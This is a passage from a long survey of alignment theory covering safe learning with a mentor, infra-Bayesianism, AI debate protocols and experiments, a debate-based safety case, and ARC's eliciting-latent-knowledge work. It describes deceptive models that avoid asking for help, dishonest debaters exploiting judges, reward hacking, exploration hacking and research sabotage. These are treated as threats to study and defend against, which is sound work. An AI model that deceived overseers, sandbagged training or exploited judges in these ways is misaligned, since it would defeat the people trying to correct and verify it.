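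The theorem also makes a very strong assumption about the adviser, who must never make a fatal choice. With the 4.6-trillion-round horizon, the theorem gives at least an 80% chance that the agent delegates no more than about 8 million times in total. A human adviser who made one fatal choice in a million would make about eight in 8 million delegations.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda applied similar caution to imitation in 2021. Their learner keeps several plausible models of a human demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator. If one model gives braking a 70% probability and swerving 30%, and another gives each 50%, the learner brakes with probability 50%, swerves with probability 30%, and asks with probability 20%. An event that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator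 in charge therefore stays unlikely with the learner in charge, and the learner asks less often over time.

Imitation is safer partly because imitating humans is a less ambitious goal. Kosoy told Petillo that a safe AI system also must be powerful enough to defend people against dangerous ones, and that this would take it far beyond the human behaviour it learned from.

### Avoiding catastrophe without a list of worlds

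Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without a list of hypotheses about the environment. In each round $t$, their agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the chance of getting through the round without a catastrophe, so the chance of getting through all of them is the product of the payoffs. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own:

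$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi(x_t)$ is what the mentor would do. Plaut and colleagues want this regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, and they want the agent to ask in a smaller and smaller share of rounds.

This is much more demanding than low average regret. Suppose each of $T$ rounds has a $1/\sqrt T$ chance of catastrophe, which is 1% for 10,000 rounds and 0.1% for a million. The average risk approaches zero as $T$ grows, but the chance of surviving every round falls from about $e^{-100}$ to about $e^{-1000}$.

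The agent never observes the payoffs, since in real life people see only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It therefore needs some reason to apply what the mentor did in one situation to another. The paper assumes that

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))\big|\ \le\ L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

If the agent copies what the mentor would do in a similar situation $x'$, the extra risk is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

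Even with this assumption, if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that rarely asks for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor never causes one. But Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent can avoid catastrophe while rarely asking if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in ordinary online learning, where no mistake is fatal.

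Some very simple classes are not learnable in that sense. Suppose a driver brakes whenever a sensor reading is above some threshold between 0 and 1. An adversary can keep choosing readings in the range where the learner is still unsure, and the learner can keep getting them wrong. Plaut and colleagues cover this case by weakening the adversary, as in smoothed analysis. The adversary can choose only a distribution that is not too concentrated, and the reading is drawn from it at random.

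The assumption about similar situations is the most doubtful. Black ice looks almost the same as a wet road, but the safe speed is much lower. The theorem allows any numerical description of the situation, so the agent could use one that places ice and water far apart. But the agent still has to measure distances in that description, and nobody knows how to check that a trained network's internal description separates every pair of situations that matters. In 2025 Plaut, Russell and colleagues extended the approach to agents that pursue rewards in environments with irreversible changes, again with a mentor and an assumption about similarity.

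All these theorems apply to algorithms explicitly designed to ask for help at the right times. They do not show that a network trained by gradient descent would do the same, and a deceptively aligned model might avoid asking. Developers could instead put the rule for asking in ordinary software around the network, as with watermarking, but that software would need a reliable signal that the network is in an unfamiliar situation.

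### When every exact hypothesis is false

Kosoy's theorem about advisers assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list of hypotheses. This assumption, called realizability, is false for any agent in the physical world. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) explains that an exact description of the world would need an astronomically large number of states, and that the world performs far more computation than an agent inside it can.

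Other agents make the problem worse. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, the simulation never ends. Kosoy told Petillo that she sees Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, as a case of this. A predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box and leave another containing a thousand dollars. The agent can't simulate a predictor that is simulating the agent. Kosoy says she has shown that her theory leads to the best behaviour in such cases.

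Her theory is called infra-Bayesianism. A Bayesian agent spreads its belief over hypotheses, each of which gives exact probabilities for what will happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead give a set of probability distributions, which leaves open whatever it can't describe. If $M(a)$ is the set that hypothesis $M$ gives for action $a$, the agent judges the action by the worst member of the set:

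$$f^M(a)=\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}\big[r(a,o)\big],$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes and $r$ is the reward. It then picks the action with the highest value of $f^M(a)$.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a corridor or cross a busy hall, and gets a reward of 1 if it arrives on time. The corridor gives it a 60% chance of arriving on time. In the hall the chance depends on the people there, and the robot's hypothesis is only that it is between 40% and 90%. The robot chooses the route with the higher worst-case expected reward, so it takes the corridor, where that is 0.6, over the hall, where it is 0.4. If it had treated every chance between 40% and 90% as equally likely, it would have expected a reward of 0.65 in the hall and gone that way. The hypothesis also allows the chance to change from trip to trip, even in response to the robot's habits, so a good record in the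 hall does not guarantee that the next trip will go well.

Now add a second hypothesis, that the chance in the hall always stays between 70% and 90%. If this is true, the hall guarantees 0.7, and a good learner should end up using it. Appel and Kosoy define regret accordingly, by comparing the learner's rewards over $T$ rounds with the value that a hypothesis guarantees:

$$\text{Regret}(M)=\max_{\theta}\Big(T\cdot\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]\Big),$$

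where $\theta$ ranges over all environments consistent with $M$, including those that react to what the learner has done.

If the robot would arrive on time on 80% of its trips through the hall, both hypotheses are true. Low regret then requires an average reward of at least about 0.7, the better of the two guarantees, but does not require 0.8. Without the second hypothesis, the robot could always use the corridor and have no regret. The agent still needs a true hypothesis on its list, but a vague hypothesis is much easier to get right than an exact one. Vague hypotheses guarantee less, though. If the robot knew nothing about either route, both would have a worst-case value of 0, and it would have no reason to prefer one.

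Appel and Kosoy justify this weaker standard by citing a theorem that, in environments of this kind, regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. No learner could therefore meet the usual standard in a reasonable time. Measuring regret against the guaranteed value avoids this problem.

### Learning from a prediction market

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm makes predictions like a betting market. Each hypothesis is a bettor with some money, and the algorithm chooses predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor with a true hypothesis would profit on average whenever the market's predictions contradicted it. No bettor can win more than all the money, so the market can't keep contradicting a true hypothesis. The size of each round's contradiction is measured from 0 to 1 by the squared Hellinger distance,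 a standard measure of how different two distributions are. With a thousand hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the contradictions add up to at most about 12, however many rounds there are.

The market also needs a pessimist, a bettor who always bets that rewards will be lower than predicted. Suppose the market keeps predicting a 90% chance that the robot will arrive on time in the hall, when the real figure is 80%. That prediction is consistent with the hypothesis that the chance is between 70% and 90%, so the bettor for that hypothesis makes no profit from the error, and the robot would expect too much from the hall. The pessimist does profit from the error, until the market corrects it.

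The algorithm chooses actions using a version of the decision-estimation coefficient, which *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) introduced. The coefficient measures how hard it is for a learner to balance acting on what it knows against finding out more. If it is small, the learner can ensure that in every round it either has little regret or learns something useful. Appel and Kosoy extended this theory to hypotheses that are sets of distributions. They proved that if the coefficient shrinks too slowly as the learner's estimates improve, no algorithm can keep regret below $T^c$ for any constant $c < 1$. If it shrinks fast enough and the learner can make good estimates, their algorithm can do so for some $c < 1$. Their upper and lower bounds do not match. In one case, the upper bound grows as $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound as $T^{1/2}$.

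They applied the theory to environments with $S$ states and $A$ actions, in episodes of $H$ steps. An adversary may choose what happens after each action, within limits that the learner has to discover. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the regret after $T$ episodes is at most

$$H\sqrt{S^3A\,T}.$$

The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$, so the new one is better for large enough $T$. With ten states, ten actions and ten steps per episode, the new bound is $1000/\sqrt T$ per episode, where the most the learner can be sure of earning is about 1. It is therefore vacuous for fewer than a million episodes and reaches 0.1 after 100 million. If both bounds assume the same scale of rewards, the new one becomes better when $T$ exceeds $S^7A$, which is also 100 million episodes in this example, so this real improvement in the theory would not be noticeable with a robot.

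Computation is a more serious obstacle, because a bound on how much data a learner needs is of little practical use if the learner can't process the data in time. Appel and Kosoy state that their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve regret that grows as $\sqrt T$ in this setting.

The result also does not cover traps that last beyond an episode, because each episode starts afresh and a true hypothesis must give the same guarantee in every round, whatever the agent has done. Delegative reinforcement learning allows traps but needs an exactly true hypothesis. Neither theorem covers irreversible mistakes and incomplete hypotheses together, though an AI system acting in the world would have to cope with both.

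### Predicting what is possible

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a simpler problem with no actions or rewards. Her main example is predicting the motion of a car. Physics and the car's design limit where it can be a moment from now, but the rest depends on the driver. The learner therefore predicts a set of outcomes. If $y$ is what happens, $\alpha$ is the predicted set, and $h^*(x)$ is the set that the true rule allows in situation $x$, the prediction is correct when

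$$y\in\alpha\subseteq h^*(x).$$

A set that leaves out what happens is overconfident, and a set that includes something impossible is underconfident. Both count as mistakes.

Kosoy proved that, with a finite number of possible outcomes, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over $N$ rounds either stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly as $\sqrt N$, or equals $N$, depending on the class of rules. In ordinary online learning, where each situation has one right answer, the middle case does not occur.

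A simple example shows where $\sqrt N$ comes from. In a certain city, drivers may turn left or right at every junction except one, where they must turn right. The learner does not know which junction this is, and seeing a car turn right does not settle whether a junction is the special one. The learner can predict "left or right" at each junction until it has seen $\sqrt N$ right turns there and no left turns, and then switch to "right only". If a car later turns left there, it switches back permanently. The learner makes at most $\sqrt N$ mistakes at the special junction. It makes at most one at any other junction, and only after more than $\sqrt N$ visits, so this happens at fewer than $\sqrt N$ junctions. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner makes at most 200 mistakes. Kosoy's theorem implies that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100.

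Predicting sets of outcomes makes it easier for the class to contain a true rule, but the theorem still assumes that it contains one. A single driver who ignores the sign would make the city's rule false. Kosoy leaves the case where no rule is true for later work and reports that, in early attempts, the classical methods did not seem to apply.

### From rewards to human values

In Appel and Kosoy's framework, the reward function is known, and delegative reinforcement learning also takes it as fixed. An agent with low regret pursues that reward well, so if the reward does not match what people want, a better regret bound could make things worse. These results specify exactly what it means to pursue a given reward well, but they do not specify alignment.

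Kosoy's proposal for filling this gap is physicalist superimitation. As she described it to Petillo, the AI would work out which computations the universe is running, which of these are agents, and which agent is its user, based on cause and effect between the user and the AI. It would then infer the user's values from their thoughts as well as their behaviour, and pursue those values more effectively than the user could. It would treat the user as a possibly imperfect learner rather than a perfect planner. Kosoy calls the approach semi-formal, and nobody has proved that an AI built this way would be aligned.

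The proposal depends on infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory in which hypotheses are about the computations the universe runs rather than what the agent will observe. David Matolcsi's *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* (2023) assesses the theory's progress on some of its founding questions and criticises the physicalist part. One difficulty is the monotonicity principle. In its original version, an agent could never prefer that a computation not run, even if that computation amounted to someone suffering. Most people's values violate this condition. Kosoy herself called it bizarre and has since reported a solution she finds satisfactory. The difficulty counts against the original proposal, but it came to light because the definitions were exact enough for people to check their consequences.

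### Three routes to use

Around the end of 2023, Kosoy described to Petillo three routes to practical use: a theory of deep learning that connects with her own theory, new algorithms that people understand, and systems built by analogy with proven ones.

The learning-theoretic agenda gives low priority to a theory of deep learning, although without one, nothing connects its theorems to the networks that companies build. New algorithms would have to compete with deep learning, and those with proofs so far handle only short lists of hypotheses or small tables of states. Some also need impractical amounts of computation.

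Kosoy's example of an analogy is deep Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table of how good each action is in each state, and it has a mathematical theory. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network and has no comparable theory, but its designers copied the idea. Developers could similarly build a system that asks for help whenever the models it considers plausible disagree, even though they could not prove it was safe.

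Analogy is the most plausible of the three routes, because AdaGrad and Adam came to be used in neural networks in much the same way. But developers could tell whether Adam worked by watching the loss. A safety method that fails only in rare, irreversible cases would give them no such signal, and those are the cases for which people wanted a proof.

Kosoy says the main bottleneck is a shortage of researchers, since the agenda has more open problems ready to work on than people to work on them. In 2023 she judged progress good for the hours spent, saw no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole project, and acknowledged that most of the work was still to come. Very few people work on this theory, so slow progress is only weak evidence against it. But a long list of open problems does not show that solving them would lead to an aligned AI system. A better test is whether robust learning can be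 made computationally efficient, because adding researchers could not overcome a proof that it can't.

Time may also be short. Kosoy told Petillo that she expected "multiple decades" to pass before AI posed a risk to humanity's existence. She said this when she thought language models were superhuman only in the breadth of their knowledge, so the forecast may be out of date. Her plan depends on long timelines more than most do, since a theory that takes decades to develop is useless if dangerous systems arrive first. MIRI, which supported her research, had already shifted its own efforts towards policy because it thought there was too little time to develop such a theory.

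## What has complexity theory done for oversight by debate?

In debate, the developer trains two AI systems to argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, in the hope that telling the truth is the best way to win. The debaters can be ordinary neural networks, so debate, unlike Kosoy's agenda, does not need a new theory of agents first. Aaronson recalls that OpenAI's alignment team was most excited about this direction when it recruited him in 2022. The team wanted to know whether theorems about interactive proofs could show how a weak but trustworthy judge might force a powerful system to tell the truth.

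### Questioning an untrusted prover

An interactive proof is a protocol in which a weak verifier checks a claim by questioning a powerful, untrusted prover. Suppose the prover claims that two graphs differ however their points are labelled. The verifier secretly picks one of them, relabels its points at random, and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the claim is true, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If it is false, the relabelled graph could equally well have come from either, so the prover is right only half the time. A lying prover has about a one in a million chance of answering 20 such questions correctly.

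In a 1992 paper, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory polynomial in the length of the question, even if the computation takes exponentially long. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game like Go, played on a large board with a limit on the number of moves.

Shamir's method needs an exact formula for the computation, because the verifier asks about values of that formula. Nobody has such a formula for a person's judgement of whether a contract is fair. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that may consult a black box, such as a human judge. A second prover who competes with the first can make up for the missing formula. Debate therefore partly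 avoids Aaronson's objection that these theorems need a mathematical statement of the claim, but only by treating the judge's answers as the specification.

### One path through the argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides who said the most true and useful things, and one side's win is the other's loss. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The full case for either answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but two strong debaters follow only the path that matters most, so the judge here never hears about the beaches or the weather.

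A sum shows why checking one path can be enough. Alice claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 50,001, but the true total is 50,000. She has to state the sum of each half, and if the two sums add up to 50,001, at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks the half he disputes, Alice splits it again, and after ten rounds a single number is left. She claims it is 38, but the judge looks and sees 37. The judge has done ten additions and checked one number. If Alice's total had been right, she could have given the correct sum every time, and Bob would have lost whichever halves he picked.

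The general theorem has a short proof. Let $H$ be a fast judging procedure that returns 1 if Alice wins. Alice can win on question $q$ if she has a first statement $x_0$ such that, for every reply $x_1$, she has a further statement $x_2$, and so on, with

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\cdots\;\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)=1 .$$

By a standard theorem, every PSPACE question can take this form, with a suitable $H$ and a number of turns polynomial in the length of the question. Optimal play therefore gives the right answer to every PSPACE question. Without an opponent, the same judge could handle only questions in NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof the judge can check directly.

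*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any question debate can decide, the number of queries the judge needs grows only as the logarithm of the question's length.

Irving and colleagues called these results analogies and did not expect any practical training method to produce debaters that can solve every PSPACE problem. The theorem shows that a weak judge need not limit what debate can settle if the debaters play optimally.

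### Flaws that neither side can find

In the sum, Bob can identify the incorrect half only if he knows what each half adds up to. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a problem that arises when a debater lacks this kind of knowledge. They had tested debate with human debaters and judges, and had stopped several ways a dishonest debater could cheat. For example, a debater could use a vague word early on and choose its meaning later. They fixed this by letting the opponent cross-examine a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued. But they found no fix for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that both sides know are wrong, although neither can find the mistake.

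Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has managed to factor. Fast tests show it is not prime, so both debaters know it has factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none below some number $X$ and none above $X$. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without learning something about where the factors are. If the honest debater could reliably identify the false claim for different values of $X$, it could use the answers to factor the number.

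Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could learn to distrust this trick. The examples from their experiments, on physics problems such as a melting iceberg or a ball on a string, were harder to spot. They also described how to build such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, then argues that it supports the answer. After enough repetitions, the debater can rely on many false subclaims that each looked reasonable. In one pair of argument trees, less than half of each tree already had about 30 claims. The largest disagreement over any single final claim was whether its probability was about 100% or 96%, which is hard for a judge to settle.

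Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. If the honest debater challenges a step at random, the judge sees a correct step in 999 debates out of 1,000. The judge sees almost the same thing when the argument is sound and a dishonest opponent claims there must be a mistake somewhere. One suggestion is to debate whether an argument is suspiciously hard to check. But an expert's suspicion often comes from seeing many similar problems, and a suspicion like that is hard to defend step by step to a layperson.

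Barnes and Christiano concluded that the original hope was too optimistic. With realistic debaters, a judge can trust an argument only if the debaters have enough computing power to check all of it, or if it would still hold with a few mistakes in it. Each of the two later protocols addresses one of these cases.

### Writing out the whole argument

In the 2023 doubly-efficient debate protocol, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest Bob can find a mistake in a $T$-step argument by checking every step, which takes time roughly proportional to $T$. A dishonest opponent may have unlimited computing power and still lose. The number of human judgements does not grow with $T$, so checking a 10,000-clause contract takes no more judgements than checking a 100-clause one.

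People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version for uncertain judgements. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of its methods. She predicts that three-quarters of people would agree the study is clearly flawed. If Bob disputes this, the developer asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

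This version depends on a number $K$, which measures how much small errors can add up. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer may change by at most $K$ points. The theorem guarantees that the right side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure. The number of human judgements is a constant multiple of $K^2$, and with $K=1$ the published protocol needs about 20 million of them to settle one disputed step. A computer-checked version of the proof has different constants. A practical version of the protocol could surely use far fewer judgements, but it would not have the theorem's guarantee.

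The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to predict very accurately how people would judge any step. More seriously, it requires that a person with enough time could check the entire argument. A model may recognise a faulty engine from its sound after hearing thousands of engines, but an argument that spells out why could be far longer than the model could write. The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments by excluding questions of this kind.

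### Letting the opponent be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to splitting claims into parts, but changed what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the mistake, only to give reasonable probabilities:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims that together would settle it.
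3. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can answer directly.

In each round, Alice gains points if Bob's new probabilities contradict the one he gave before and she named the right direction, and loses points if she named the wrong one. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's probabilities. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches one drawn at random using Bob's first probability.

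Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true, which is consistent with his view that the whole claim is false. Whichever subclaim Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob's 90% is wrong by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, and she earns almost nothing.

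Bob could abuse this freedom by casting a little doubt on every part of a sound argument. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that can withstand such doubts, which the paper calls stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}]\ \le\ \rho\,\epsilon .$$

If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs only a majority of them, $\rho$ is 2. If it needs all ten, as in a mathematical proof, $\rho$ is 10. A 1% doubt about each subclaim can therefore lead to up to 2% doubt about the conclusion in the first case and up to 10% in the second.

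The main theorem has two halves. If Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average by being honest, where $d$ is the number of times the protocol splits a claim. This holds however much computing power Bob has. And for every strategy of Alice's, honest or not, some Bob with limited computing power can ensure that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Alice's payoff}]\ \le\ \frac{\Pr[\text{Alice is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta .$$

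A smaller slack $\eta$ requires a larger Bob, but $\eta$ can be as small as one likes, so an Alice who is often wrong earns less than an honest one. So if Alice chooses the best strategy she can, knowing that Bob will respond as well as he can, she answers nearly all questions correctly.

The second half uses the theory of regret to construct Bob. The procedure repeatedly looks for a way Alice could tell his probabilities from the truth, then corrects them by gradient descent. A regret bound limits the number of corrections. But every correction uses the true answers, so nobody could run this procedure. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists but leaves open whether training would find him.

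His size is also a problem. With $q$ subclaims per split and a question of $n$ bits, Bob needs on the order of

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}$$

steps, each of which may consult Alice's strategy. Suppose Alice splits claims into ten parts, three times over, and $\rho$ is 2. To guarantee that she is right at least 95% of the time, the bound allows Bob about $2.5\times10^{17}$ steps for every bit of the question, ignoring constant factors. The complete argument has only 1,000 final subclaims, so it would be much easier to check them all. The protocol's advantage over checking everything appears only for enormous arguments. A trained Bob might need far less computation than the bound allows, but the theorem does not establish that.

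Like the malware filter's guarantee, this one holds only on average, so it allows rare disasters. The protocol also rejects a true claim if every argument Alice can find for it is unstable. That is a sensible way to fail, but it could make the protocol useless for some kinds of question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving exact mathematical steps to a proof-checking program and debating the rest. The first version of their paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

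### What the experiments tested

The 2018 paper included a small experiment in which the debaters played close to optimally. They saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. The judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels. In the debates, the honest side won 88.9% of the time, counting a win only if it would have beaten all nine possible lies. It won only 74.4% of the time when the liar didn't have to commit to one digit in advance. The debaters found their moves by search rather than training, and they couldn't lie about a pixel, so the experiment shows the advantage of honesty in an unusually favourable case.

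*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) summarises experiments up to 2024 on debate in natural language, which gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues, among others, found that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters could read something that the judge couldn't. Kenton and colleagues found that this benefit did not carry over to debates in which the judge had much the same information as the debaters. The second case matters more for oversight, because a superhuman system's advantage would often lie in its reasoning rather than in access to a hidden document.

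*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains part of this pattern. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which a single model argues without an opponent. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Debate made no difference in two pairings of models. In those pairings, the judge treated criticism as testimony to summarise, and checked claims much less often than it did without a critic.

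Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less work. In the 2018 theorem, by contrast, extra rounds expand the class of problems debate can decide from NP to PSPACE. The experiment therefore supports the claim that criticism helps weak judges, but it is not evidence that long debates are more powerful than short ones.

Training is a harder test of debate, because a debater trained against a judge can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a large model on difficult mathematics questions, with a fixed language model as the judge. The baseline model was trained for the judge's approval without an opponent. Debate reached higher peak accuracy than the baseline and recovered 45% of the performance gap, which is usually measured between a weakly supervised model and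 one trained on correct answers. The improvement also lasted through many more training steps. With an even weaker judge, the baseline model soon learned to win approval with wrong answers, while an extra round of debate made up for the judge's weakness.

These results are encouraging because the experiment trained all of a capable model's weights. But the researchers think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge by default. They prevented this partly by limiting debaters to 150 words. The debate theorems need no such limits, because they assume the judge answers the final question correctly. The experiment's method was inspired by the theory, but its judge violates this central assumption.

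It also matters whether the judge is a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared human and AI judges, giving each human participant only one debate so that earlier ones could not influence them. The finding in its title is encouraging for the theory, which was always meant for human judges, but it is a problem for developers who would like to save human time by letting a weaker model judge most of the debates.

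Nobody appears to have published an experiment with prover-estimator debate. One could test its main features with language models by having Bob state probabilities and rewarding Alice for predicting his errors. Knowing how often people's ordinary arguments are stable would be particularly useful, because the theorem gives no guarantee for an honest Alice whose arguments are unstable.

### A safety case built on debate

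Buhl and colleagues, most of whom worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, have set out what else a developer would need to show. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their sketch depends on future research and covers an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, on tasks that would take a human one or two weeks. It then sends out a report, and the developers reset the data centre. The danger is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by producing false results.

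The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small in use, because debate training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

A debate theorem mainly supports the second claim. The third relies on another kind of theorem from online learning. If no single decision can lose more than $b$, and the developer retrains the agent after every $k$ decisions, the total loss over $T$ decisions is at most on the order of

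$$b\,k\sqrt{T},$$

provided that the training objective is perfect. With a million decisions and retraining after every 100, this allows a loss of $100{,}000\,b$, as much as if one decision in ten went as badly as possible. Such a guarantee is acceptable only if $b$ is small, so the sketch covers only settings in which a few errors cannot do much harm. For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that the remaining errors could all be part of one coordinated plan. An agent with a 1% error rate would make about ten harmful moves in a thousand, and the data centre would have to withstand all ten together.

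No theorem proves the first claim, that training reaches nearly optimal play, and gradient descent might get stuck. The best evidence that it won't is that algorithms can quickly solve much simpler games, in which a table can list every strategy.

A model might also avoid good strategies on purpose, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, if a model could raise a convincing objection to a certain kind of sabotage but never does so in training, training can't reward it for raising the objection. This resembles deceptive alignment. The same model would normally play both debaters, so Bob might hold back against Alice. Her score would then be misleading, because a high score is evidence of honesty only if Bob is trying to beat her. One possible check is to train Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If her score hardly falls, Bob was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues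 call the lack of a reliable way to check for exploration hacking a major gap, though they are optimistic about closing it. They think that showing a model has not passed up large rewards is a better-defined problem than showing it isn't scheming.

The other missing premise is that human judgement errs only in manageable ways. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but systematic ones don't, because debaters can look for them. In the sum example, suppose the judge reads 1,023 of the 1,024 numbers correctly but always reads one badly written 1 as a 7. Alice can claim a total that is 6 too high and put the whole error on that number. Bob traces the error to that number, the judge reads a 7, and Alice wins every time.

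More realistic versions of this problem include arguments that appeal to people's biases, or that use a word in different senses in different subclaims. A judge who sees only the last subclaim would miss the change of meaning, and prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to expose it. Developers could hold trial debates on questions with known answers and see how often the judges go wrong. But judges who are reliable about mathematics may not be reliable about the quality of a research plan. The sketch also replaces most human judging with a model that imitates it, and that model would have to be trustworthy too.

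A debate can produce a correct answer and still cause harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that honest debaters who follow the rules can still disclose information they should not, because they choose what goes into the transcript.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case for safety on this basis. They hope to combine it with independent evidence, such as tests of the agent's behaviour or studies of its internals, so that the case never depends on a single argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally because they mostly justify a finished system, whereas engineers in industries where accidents kill people use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Debate is at least part of how the agent learns, so developers could start collecting the evidence during training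 and change the protocol if the judges kept making the same mistake.

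## What has the Alignment Research Center's theory programme achieved?

Debate can expose a false claim only if one of the debaters is willing and able to attack it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead tries to work out what a network has learned, or how it is likely to behave, from the network itself. ARC began in 2021 by looking for a method that would succeed in the worst case. It now tries to estimate a network's average behaviour more efficiently than testing can, and its main theorems so far cover networks with random weights.

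### Asking a model what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out, even when people can't check it. ARC's standard example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after each possible plan. Another, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer.

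Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One translates the predictor's conclusions into answers. The other answers with whatever a person watching the cameras would believe. They agree whenever the cameras are reliable. But if a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, the first reporter answers that the diamond is gone and the second that it is safe.

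ARC looked for a way to train the first kind of reporter, using Christiano's method of rejecting any proposal that fails in some plausible story. For example, developers could favour simple reporters, hoping that translating is simpler than imitating a person. This fails if the predictor represents the world so differently from people that the translation needs a longer program than the imitation. Developers could penalise slow reporters instead, but this fails if the translation takes longer to run than the imitation. ARC considered many such proposals and found a counterexample to each. The counterexamples show that none of the proposals is guaranteed to work, but they are not evidence of how often ordinary training would produce the wrong reporter.

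### Presuming independence

ARC then asked more generally what it means to explain a network's behaviour. A proof is one kind of explanation, but its worst-case allowances for small errors add up quickly, as Gross and colleagues found with their toy transformers. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed using heuristic arguments instead. In a heuristic argument, one presumes that quantities are independent until somebody points out why they are not.

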